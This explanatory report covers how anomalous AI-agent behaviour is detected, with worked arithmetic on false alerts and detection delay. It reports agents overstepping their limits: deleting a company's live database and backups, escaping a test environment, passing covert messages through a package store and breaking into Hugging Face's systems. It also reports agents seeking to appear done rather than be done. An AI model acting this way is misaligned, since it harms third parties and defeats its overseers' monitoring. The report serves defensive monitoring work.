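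The identity check works only on the computer where the agent runs. The trade supplier could use it to look for undeclared agents on its office machines, although only about one in three of the detector's scans caught an agent that ran intermittently. The maker of the accounting package could not use the check, because the maker receives the agent's requests but cannot see the agent's connection to a model.

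A service could also test a client by asking it questions about a text. Xu and Li had eight language models answer questions about invented reports of several hundred words, and the models got 772 of 800 right. Two simple scripts got 21 and 4 out of 100. A correct answer is evidence that a model answered that question, but the client could still send its later requests from a script. A person could also answer correctly, so the test separates agents from scripts but would not have settled whether the manager made Monday's change.

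### Suspicion and proof

Suppose the maker of the accounting package did record behaviour and told the office manager that the new account number had appeared in its field all at once, with no pointer movement before the click on "save". The manager would then have good reason to ask colleagues whether anyone has installed an assistant, check the browser's list of extensions, and ask the vendor for its trace of Monday afternoon. Any of these might produce a record that identifies the agent directly.

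The behaviour alone does not prove that an agent made the change. The manager may have pasted the number and moved between fields with the tab key, or a thief with the password may have used an automation script. Even if the visitor was an agent, its typing would not identify who had told it to change the details, and might not identify which agent it was. The chance that a flagged change was an agent's depends on how common agents are among the package's users, so an F1 of 0.999 does not mean that the chance is 99.9%.

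Ordinary-looking typing is only weak evidence that a person did the work. If an employee blames an agent for a change, slow, irregular typing makes the story less believable, but three of the detectors tested by Choudhary and colleagues mistook about a third of agent sessions for human ones. The firm should not discipline anyone on that basis alone. The valve manufacturer's shop should also be cautious, because an order that looks automated may come from a customer who dictates. It can ask for confirmation by email, which that customer can give as easily as anyone else.

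## What counts as odd behaviour, and how it is detected

Suppose the vendor's trace shows that the agent, not the manager, changed the valve manufacturer's bank details. The change could still have been routine. To raise an alert at 16:12 on Monday, a person or program would have needed some expectation of what the agent should do with such a letter. An anomaly is an action or sequence of actions that departs from a stated expectation, so the same action can be anomalous under one expectation and ordinary under another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes anomaly detection as identifying departures from "normal or expected" behaviour. Normal and expected behaviour can differ, because an agent may regularly do something its operator never wanted.

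### Four standards of oddness

An operator can compare an action with the agent's own past, with its task, with the rules it works under, or with what a person in the same role would do. Suppose the trade supplier's agent has a standing instruction to keep supplier details up to date, and has permission to edit any supplier but not to make payments. Monday's change then looks like this:

| Standard | Expectation | Monday's change |
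|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | It changes bank details two or three times a month, minutes after a letter arrives | Normal |
| The task | It keeps supplier details up to date | Normal |
| The rules | It may edit suppliers but not pay them | Normal |
| A person in the role | An office manager phones the supplier before redirecting £18,400 | Odd |

A detector that had learned the agent's habits perfectly, or that enforced every rule the firm had, would not have raised an alert. Monday's change violated only one expectation, which was probably unwritten because the firm had never needed to tell its office manager to pick up the phone.

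Other actions are odd by only one of the other standards. Entering a first invoice in German departs from the agent's past behaviour, but entering invoices is its task, no rule forbids German, and the manager would have entered it too. If the agent opens a letter about a supplier's new address and also deletes that supplier's old price lists, the deletion goes beyond the task, even if the agent has permission and both it and its manager clear out old files most days. Entering an invoice an hour after the accountant closed the month's books breaks a rule, although the agent often enters invoices at that hour and a busy manager might have entered it too.

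Detecting odd behaviour depends heavily on stating what is expected, as an experiment with coding agents shows. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied three products in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

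Of the 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed, 132 broke only rules that were in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. Without the missing rules, the checkers approved between 67% and 92% of forbidden actions, depending on the product. When the researchers added those rules to the requests, the checkers approved between 8% and 26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. The added rules were complete because they came from the answer key, but a firm's own rules seldom are.

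### Odd actions and harmful actions

Odd behaviour is not always harmful. An agent that enters forty invoices at three in the morning may only be catching up after a fault at the mail provider. Looking up the same supplier twice in one run is also odd but does little harm. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts such detours as a type of anomaly even when the agent completes its task, because they waste resources.

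An agent's harmful actions can look sensible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic notes that overeager actions are tricky to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving but go further than the user authorised.

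A detector that learns what is normal from an agent's own record will treat an error as normal if the agent has made it from the start. Suppose that since its first day the agent has booked delivery charges to the wrong cost code, six times a day at £12.50 each. After 250 working days the accounts contain 1,500 wrong entries worth £18,750. A detector trained on the agent's first month would have learned from about 120 delivery charges, all under the wrong code, so if the vendor then corrected the fault, it would flag the first correct entry. A rule that matches each type of charge to a code would find the error at once, and an accountant might find it by noticing that the accounts show no spending on deliveries.

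### Fixed rules and statistical baselines

Fixed rules are the detectors that need the least computing power. A rule compares details of an action, such as the tool's name and the amount, with a list or a limit, and when triggered it produces an alert that identifies the rule. "Alert if the agent changes bank details" and "hold any invoice above £5,000" are examples. Rules run in a fraction of a millisecond and anyone can see why they fired, but they cover only behaviour that somebody thought of in advance.

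Rules can also check an agent's work against its own record. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested two such checks. One recalculated the agent's reported total from the figures its tools had returned, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failed runs and flagged none of the 63 sound ones, though with so few sound runs the true false-positive rate could still be almost 5%. A statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 11 sound runs (17%). Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, but the unchanged checks also caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs and again flagged no sound run. The tasks were simple enough to have a correct total and a known list of required calls, which much office work lacks.

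The trade supplier could use a check of the second type, requiring a recorded confirmation before any change of bank details. Monday's run had no recorded confirmation, so the check would have flagged it.

A statistical baseline is built from measurements of ordinary runs instead of hand-written rules. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detectors, uses the duration of each call to the model and the number of tokens going in and out, summarised by their average, extremes and spread. The detector works out what is typical, measures how far each new run is from it, and raises an alert if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. If an agent enters 30 invoices on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 52 invoices is 4.4 standard deviations above average and would exceed a threshold of 3. The score does not show the cause, so someone has to check whether the agent malfunctioned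 or just had more invoices to enter at the end of the quarter.

Dubey's monitor is a more elaborate version. It predicts each step's measurements from those of earlier steps and adds up the prediction errors, so that many small deviations can trigger an alert. It learns only from sound runs, so nobody has to collect examples of failure. However, when Dubey trained it on one language model's runs and applied it to another's, it flagged 75% of sound runs and its AUROC was 0.53. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Retraining on the second model's runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. A vendor that switches its agent to a new model could therefore make a customer's baseline useless.

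Dubey also concludes that no such monitor can detect a wrong but well-formed value without something outside the record to compare it with. For example, a fraudster's account number has eight digits, like the manufacturer's, so the monitor can't tell from the record alone that it is wrong.

### Models that read the whole sequence

Some faults are visible only in how an agent's steps fit together. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a small neural network that takes a written task and the agent's list of steps, and gives a verdict on the whole sequence. A sentence encoder turns the task and each step into numbers. One part of the network condenses the task into 128 numbers, while another reads the steps in order and condenses them into 128 more. The network then reconstructs the steps from this summary. A large gap between the two sets of numbers suggests that the plan does not suit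 the task, while a poor reconstruction suggests that it is unlike the 5,752 good plans used in training.

Trajectory Guard reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.88 on one synthetic test set and 0.94 on another. It took 32 milliseconds per sequence on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor. Three standard statistical methods scored between 0.53 and 0.69 on the same data. Flagging every sequence would have scored about 0.63, which is better than two of the three. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of good sequences. If that rate held at the trade supplier, which has about 80 runs a day, the manager would get about four false alerts daily.

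The anomalies in this test were also rather obvious. GPT-5 made them by inserting one to three misplaced steps into good sequences. In one example, an agent adjusting a family's phone contract also searched for new applications to download. Monday's run, by contrast, had no misplaced step. Inserting steps also lengthens a sequence, and Advani reports that long valid sequences are harder to reconstruct, so the scores may partly reflect length. The network caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but these contained no good sequences, so they could not be used to measure false alarms.

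Liu and colleagues built TrajAD, a detector that judges whether a run is faulty and also identifies the first faulty step. It is a small (four-billion-parameter) language model that reads the agent's reasoning, action and result at each step. To train it, the researchers took good runs, altered one step in each, and had another language model write a plausible continuation, so they knew where every fault was. The resulting dataset had more than 60,000 runs, half of them faulty.

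TrajAD's F1, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without the special training. It identified the faulty step correctly 54% of the time, while models without that training did so less than 10% of the time. When Liu and colleagues withheld one type of task from training, the model detected faults in that type almost as well, but it located the faulty step correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 53% for a model trained on all types. Locating the fault lets an agent return to the step before it and try again. It also saves a reviewer time, although not much in a run as short as Monday's. It could save much more in a run of a hundred steps, but a reviewer who trusted the step number would often start in the wrong place.

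### A second language model as judge

The most expensive common method is to give a general-purpose language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and ask whether anything is wrong. This needs no training data, and the model can explain its answer in words. In Advani's comparison, three commercial models reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95 and took 556 to 734 milliseconds per check. These are older models, so current ones may do better. The delay matters little at the trade supplier, where checking all 400 actions would add about four minutes of waiting a day. The price may matter more. According to Dubey, having a second model judge every step costs more than running the agent.

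Developers therefore often start with filters that need less computation. *TraceDance* (2026), a system for finding particular behaviours in large collections of traces, scans them with ordinary programs and sends only the matches to a small language model. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in Claude Code. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check. A language model gives a quick yes or no on the rest, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

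On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions missed, from 6.6% to 17%, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

A judge comes closest to applying the standard of a person in the role, and in some tests it does better than people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check stopped 89%. Yet in Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions. This is probably because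 a judge can recognise a clearly dangerous command without being given a rule, but needs the relevant rule to tell deleting a colleague's file from deleting one's own.

A stronger checking model does not supply that rule. When Yang and colleagues gave one to OpenAI's Codex, the stronger model approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, five more than the default model. Tool results did not help on their own either. In a common test across nine models, the judges missed 58% of forbidden actions when they saw only the request and the agent's commands, and 62% when they also saw the tool results. When the rules were explicit, they missed 9% without the tool results and 2% with them. At the trade supplier, a judge would need both the instruction to confirm new bank details by phone and enough of the trace to establish that nobody had done so.

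Judges are also inconsistent. Claude Code's check reviewed the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Dubey's judge, a Google model, caught 55% of failures overall. It caught every case where an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases where a tool had returned corrupted content.

A language model used to judge agents' traces can be worse than no judge if it is badly trained. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a model on about 80,000 examples, roughly 90% of them concerned with attacks. It answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security correctly, but when it examined 15 harmless traces, it called ten malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five "suspicious". One workflow that it mistook for data theft queried a database, made a PDF report and emailed it. A detector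 that makes this mistake would be useless in an office, although 15 traces are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

### Why scores on test data may not carry over

The 66.7% figure also appears in other papers, including Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026). Zavrak's summary of earlier work is an unreliable guide to the detectors, since it lists Del Rosario's language model as a conventional classifier and Trajectory Guard as a set of rules. The paper's experiments are more useful because they measure how much the choice of test can inflate a score.

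Zavrak trained detectors to separate normal sessions from attacked ones, mostly using a benchmark with 80 tasks and about 4,400 sessions. The usual procedure is to divide sessions at random into a training set and a test set. Each task has about 55 sessions, so nearly every task ends up in both sets. Different tasks use different tools. If most training sessions that used a certain pair of calendar tools were attacked, a detector can label every such test session as attacked and usually be right, without having learned anything about attacks. To prevent this, Zavrak divided the sessions by task, so that no task appeared in both sets.

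A detector that used only the tool names, the length of the responses and a code number for the arguments had an AUROC of 0.90 under the random split and 0.64 when tested on new tasks. The AUROC of detectors that also read the content of the calls fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89. The best content-based method reached 0.975 on new tasks but still flagged 7% of normal sessions. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler problems, four standard methods flagged 21% to 31% of normal sessions.

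Even keeping training and test tasks separate may not be enough, because the sessions still come from the same source. In Zavrak's main benchmark, eight language models produced the normal sessions but only one produced the attacked ones, so a detector might partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five detectors on one synthetic benchmark and tested them on another. All five did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them, which read the full text of each session, had scored 0.999 on the first benchmark. The word that counted most towards a harmless verdict was "2026", which the software used to generate the data had put in 74% of ordinary training sessions and under 5% of attacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the score,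 because many other words also distinguished the two kinds of session.

A released language-model judge trained on neither benchmark did much better on the second, with an AUROC of 0.93, although its developers had evaluated it on that benchmark. General-purpose judges may therefore transfer better than detectors trained on synthetic traces.

The main results from Advani and from Liu and colleagues are open to similar doubts, because a language model helped write the anomalies in both tests. An operator can check a vendor's claim about false alarms without harmful examples. The trade supplier could run a detector over the past month's 8,000 or so actions, nearly all of which were presumably fine, and count the alerts.

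### Eight false alerts a day

A detector with accurate scores can still produce mostly false alerts, because harmful actions are rare. Assume that one in 10,000 of the trade supplier's actions is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones. At 400 actions a day, a year of 250 working days looks like this:

| | Harmful actions | Ordinary actions |
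|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | about 2,000 |
| No alert | 0.5 | about 97,990 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |

The manager gets eight false alerts a day and a true one about every five weeks. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, follows from the share of actions that are harmful (h), the share of those that the detector catches (c) and the false-positive rate (f):

precision = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.019998) ≈ 0.0047

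At these rates, about one alert in 210 would be true. Catching every harmful action would improve that only to one in 200, while reducing false positives would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and caught 83% of harmful ones, the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code, about one alert in 49 would be true. For half the alerts to be true at the original catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one ordinary action in about 10,500.

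The number of false alerts also depends on whether the detector checks each action or each run. If it gave one verdict per run, with the same 2% error rate, 80 runs a day would produce 1.6 false alerts, and one alert in 43 would be true. This assumes that a run of five actions is no more likely to trigger a false alert than a single action.

The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, but published tests use far higher rates. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.88, but when they recalculated its results for a rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were plainly harmless, and 0.039 when all of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A firm whose agent often does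 unusual but legitimate things should expect precision nearer the lower figure.

False alerts sometimes share a cause, which can make them easier to deal with. If five of eight false alerts concern the same supplier's oddly formatted invoices, a manager can add an exception for them. But that exception would also suppress the alert for a harmful action involving that supplier.

### Alerts only for irreversible actions

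Another way to reduce alerts is to send them only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about 800 of the trade supplier's 100,000 yearly actions would be irreversible, and the 2% error rate would produce 16 false alerts a year instead of 2,000.

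How many of the remaining alerts are true depends on where the harm lies. If harmful actions were no more common among irreversible actions than elsewhere, precision would stay at one in 210, and the firm would catch a harmful action about once in thirteen years. The restriction improves precision only if harm is concentrated in the actions it keeps:

| Actions that can trigger an alert | Harmful actions among them | Caught per year | False alerts per year | True alerts |
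|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9.5 | 2,000 | 1 in 210 |
| Irreversible, 0.8% of the total | 10 | 9.5 | 16 | 1 in 2.7 |
| Irreversible, 0.8% of the total | 5 | 4.75 | 16 | 1 in 4.3 |
| Irreversible, 10% of the total | 5 | 4.75 | 200 | 1 in 43 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for this firm. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and an agent that answers mail sends far more messages than one that edits code. If half of the trade supplier's 80 daily runs end with a reply, 40 of its 400 daily actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's sample, a language model judged which calls were irreversible.

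The restriction would also have missed Monday's change, because the manager can reverse it by typing the old account number back in. The payment is hard to reverse, but the manager makes the payments, so no action by the agent would have triggered an alert. The misplaced delivery charges would go unnoticed too, because an accountant can correct each entry.

The firm could instead choose which actions trigger an alert by what those actions make possible. Bank details change about 30 times a year, and a fixed rule is enough to flag every change. If one of the year's ten harmful actions is a fraudulent change, the rule will always flag it, and about one in 30 alerts will be true.

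## How long odd behaviour goes unnoticed

Detection delay runs from an odd action until a responsible person recognises it as odd, so an unread alert does not end it. A rule that flags every change of bank details would have raised an alert at 16:12 on Monday. But if the alert went to an inbox the office manager opens only on Fridays, the manager would have read it three days after paying.

### The five stages of detection delay

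First, a system has to record the act. The record then has to become visible to people who might check it. Someone has to look at it and recognise the act as odd, and the news has to reach a person who can do something about it. Suppose the trade supplier had a part-time bookkeeper who read the accounting package's log every morning, and the package updated its customers' view of the log once an hour:

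| Stage | What happens to Monday's change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The package writes the log line | Monday 16:12 |
| Visible | The line appears in the firm's view of the log | Monday 17:00 |
| Looked at | The bookkeeper opens the log | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Recognised | The bookkeeper doubts the new bank details | Tuesday 09:20 |
| Passed on | The manager, who can hold the payment, returns from a site visit | Tuesday 13:00 |

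The delay is 20 hours and 48 minutes. If a detector checked the line within a second of it appearing at 17:00 and emailed the bookkeeper, it would save no time, because the bookkeeper has already gone home and the manager is out until 13:00 the next day. If the detector texted the manager instead, the delay could fall to 48 minutes, provided the manager read the text and took it seriously. To cut the delay further, the package would have to check the request as it arrived, without waiting for the hourly update.

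A detector that reads a log can't find actions missing from it. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI split one service into several, and a wrong setting on one of them caused it to drop events from the audit logs that OpenAI provides to API customers. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the gap from customers and opened an incident on 19 February 2026, about three months after the split. A daily count of log entries might have revealed the fault much sooner.

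### The average delay with regular reviews

Many firms will rely on somebody reading the record at intervals. Suppose a review takes place every P days, and each review has a chance r of recognising a particular odd act. If the act is equally likely to happen at any time between two reviews, the next review comes P/2 days later on average. The average number of reviews needed is 1/r, and each one after the first adds P days:

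mean delay = P/2 + P(1/r − 1) = P(1/r − 1/2)

With weekly reviews and r = 0.5, the mean delay is 7 × (2 − 0.5) = 10.5 days. Other combinations give these averages:

| Time between reviews | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 66.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |

A daily glance that catches one odd act in ten is therefore about as quick, on average, as a weekly review that catches half. The formula covers only the time until someone looks at the record and recognises the act as odd. Any delay before the record appears, or before the news reaches the manager, adds to the total.

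The delay also varies widely around the average. With weekly reviews and r = 0.5, the firm recognises half of all odd acts within seven days, but one in sixteen gets past four reviews. If the firm deletes its records after 30 days, each act goes through only four or five weekly reviews, so up to about 6% (0.5⁴) are never recognised. If r is only 0.1, that limit rises to 66%. Keeping the records for 90 days would allow at least twelve reviews and reduce it to 28%.

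These figures assume that every review covers every log entry the firm still holds. A bookkeeper who reads only the entries added since last week has only one chance to recognise each odd act, so with r = 0.5, half of those acts are never recognised, however long the firm keeps the log.

They also assume that the reviews are independent, so a miss this week does not make a miss next week more likely. This is often false when the same person does every review. Suppose the bookkeeper always recognises half of the kinds of error and never recognises the other half. The average r is still 0.5, but the share of acts that nobody ever recognises is 50%, not 6%. The delivery charges that the agent books to the wrong cost code are a likely example. If the bookkeeper believes the code is right, a fifth review is no more likely to catch the error than the first. Giving one of the reviews to a different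 person would probably help more than adding another by the same person.

### Checking a sample of actions

Reading all 400 of the agent's daily actions takes hours, so the trade supplier might check a random 5%, or 20 a day. An error that happens once has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If the agent makes the same error 20 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

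The agent misbooks six delivery charges a day, so it would reach 20 misbooked charges within four working days. After 59, or about ten working days, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 95%. Sampling can therefore find a frequent small error fairly soon, but it is a poor way to find a single fraudulent change of bank details.

The 64% chance holds only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample and the firm picks each action independently. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, the chance drops to 40%. If the firm picks whole runs instead, and all 20 errors occurred in one run, the chance is back to 5%. If the bookkeeper always picks actions from the morning and the agent makes its errors overnight, the chance is zero.

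### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to the company's infrastructure provider removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

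The deletion took nine seconds. The delay in detecting it was at most about a day, because Crane published the account the next day. It was probably much shorter, because Crane's customers depend on the software to run their businesses.

Noticing the deletion quickly did little to limit the damage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its list of AI incidents, describes a 30-hour outage and significant loss of data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand. Even an alert one second after the deletion would have come too late. A separate backup, or a request for confirmation before the deletion, would have helped more.

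### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a language model to review the work of the coding agents its employees use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, examines an agent's tool calls and written reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session. People then review suspicious sessions.

In about its first five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, or at most one in 10,000, led to alerts of moderate severity. This count does not show how many odd sessions the monitor missed. A member of OpenAI's staff, discussing the system publicly, said the main problem was that agents were obsessed with completing a task, or with seeming to complete it.

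The 30 minutes start when the session ends. If an agent does something odd ten minutes into a three-hour session, the review could come three hours and twenty minutes after the act, and a person then has to read the alert. A review on this schedule is far quicker than a weekly one and fast enough for errors that an engineer can reverse, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to have the monitor check actions before they run.

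### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, where they hoped to find answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The circumstances were therefore unlike those of an office agent. The case is still valuable because OpenAI later published a technical report with dates for the early signs and for what its staff did about them:

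| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in an internal store of software packages | No reported observer | Other agents find such messages and add their own |
| About 26 May | Agents use the store as a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | The leaders of the July response remain unaware of the message board's existence |
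| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call responders | They trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of the store | Incident responders | They find that agents had taken control of the store, and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | Hugging Face ends the intrusion and discloses it on 16 July |
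| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Incident responders | They begin stopping the tests the same day |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up among files the agents had saved | Both companies | They connect the two investigations |

The length of the detection delay depends on whose discovery is counted. The internal team saw the message board about two weeks after the first message. It took OpenAI 69 days from the first message, and nine from the start of the break-in, to understand that its agents had probably broken into another company. The starting date is also uncertain, because OpenAI's investigators later found a file that an agent had written to the store on 20 April.

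Systems had recorded the signs from late May, 27 June and 5 July, and people had looked at them. The failures came afterwards. On 27 June the responders worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board, but did not consider this serious enough to stop the test. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response did not know about the message board. They dealt with the damage to the store and let the tests resume. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

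The 5 July alert was also accidental, in a sense. The agents had been exchanging messages for weeks without disturbing anyone's work. Their activity led to a full incident response only when its volume made the store stop working.

Hugging Face noticed sooner. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. Their last action came on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after they first obtained data, so detection took less time than that. Hugging Face's own timeline starts on 9 July, which makes the whole episode about four and a half days long.

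Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the break-in from a combination of security signals, which it uses language models to sort through. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have added to the delay. Hugging Face also used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it says usually takes days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model that it could run on its own computers.

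Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI received its own alert, and it began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's tests by comparing their records.

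### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI's monitors of agents' written reasoning did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible but probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A page would also not have been enough on its own, since the alert on 27 June reached the right people two weeks before the break-in and they let the test continue.

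OpenAI's new rules address that problem. Staff are on call at all hours for the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, nothing stopped until somebody recognised that the behaviour was serious. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. Such rules interrupt more legitimate work when false alerts are common, because staff cannot always explain an alert in time.

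### The later search of OpenAI's logs

The Hugging Face investigation led OpenAI to search its records for other cases. On 28 July, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. It had found nothing as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Two months after the first disclosure, OpenAI was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. One person with knowledge of the matter estimated that the number of incidents found had grown to about two dozen by mid-September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which summarised the Reuters report in *消息称OpenAI仍未全面掌控失控智能体活动 已发生24起不当事件* (2026). The number was still rising as staff went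 through the logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months.

The amount of material explains part of the delay. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts it at roughly 50 petabytes. OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did, but for months nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. Sources in the Reuters report said that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents. OpenAI said that its lawyers had not prevented a deeper investigation.

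Outsiders brought several of the known cases to public attention:

| Activity | When it happened | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Thousands of posts on a German wiki | From May | Outside researchers | 4 September |
| Activity on 12 more websites | Partly May to July | Outside researchers | By 9 September |
| Six further incidents | Various | OpenAI | By 17 September |
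| Activity involving several US government agencies | Not stated | Outside researchers | 25 September |
| Leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users | OpenAI declined to say when the images were posted | OpenAI | 25 September |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on the German wiki, a site for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The wiki's moderators had noticed something odd much earlier and were deleting the agents' pages in June, according to Fortune (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with OpenAI, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* also says that OpenAI already knew about the episode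 when the researchers published.

The public learned of the wiki posts about four months after they began, but somebody at OpenAI may have known within weeks, so the time until publication is not OpenAI's detection delay. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six incidents, the first that OpenAI published under that framework.

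Details in Fortune (2026) show how small the traces on the 12 other websites could be. Agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. At Vanderbilt University, a public page of visitor statistics recorded agents requesting the same news page tens of thousands of times. These traces were publicly visible, but few people had a reason to look at them.

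No public breakdown of the two dozen incidents appears to exist, so there is no way to tell what share outsiders found first. It is also unclear whether the two dozen include the wiki and the 12 websites. Other reports count different things. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), but one incident can affect many organisations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. "Episode" is presumably a much broader category than "incident" is for the two dozen. The independent review of the Hugging Face break-in does not provide the missing breakdown either, because OpenAI limited it to roughly the week of the break-in, according to Fortune.

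### How long human intruders go unnoticed

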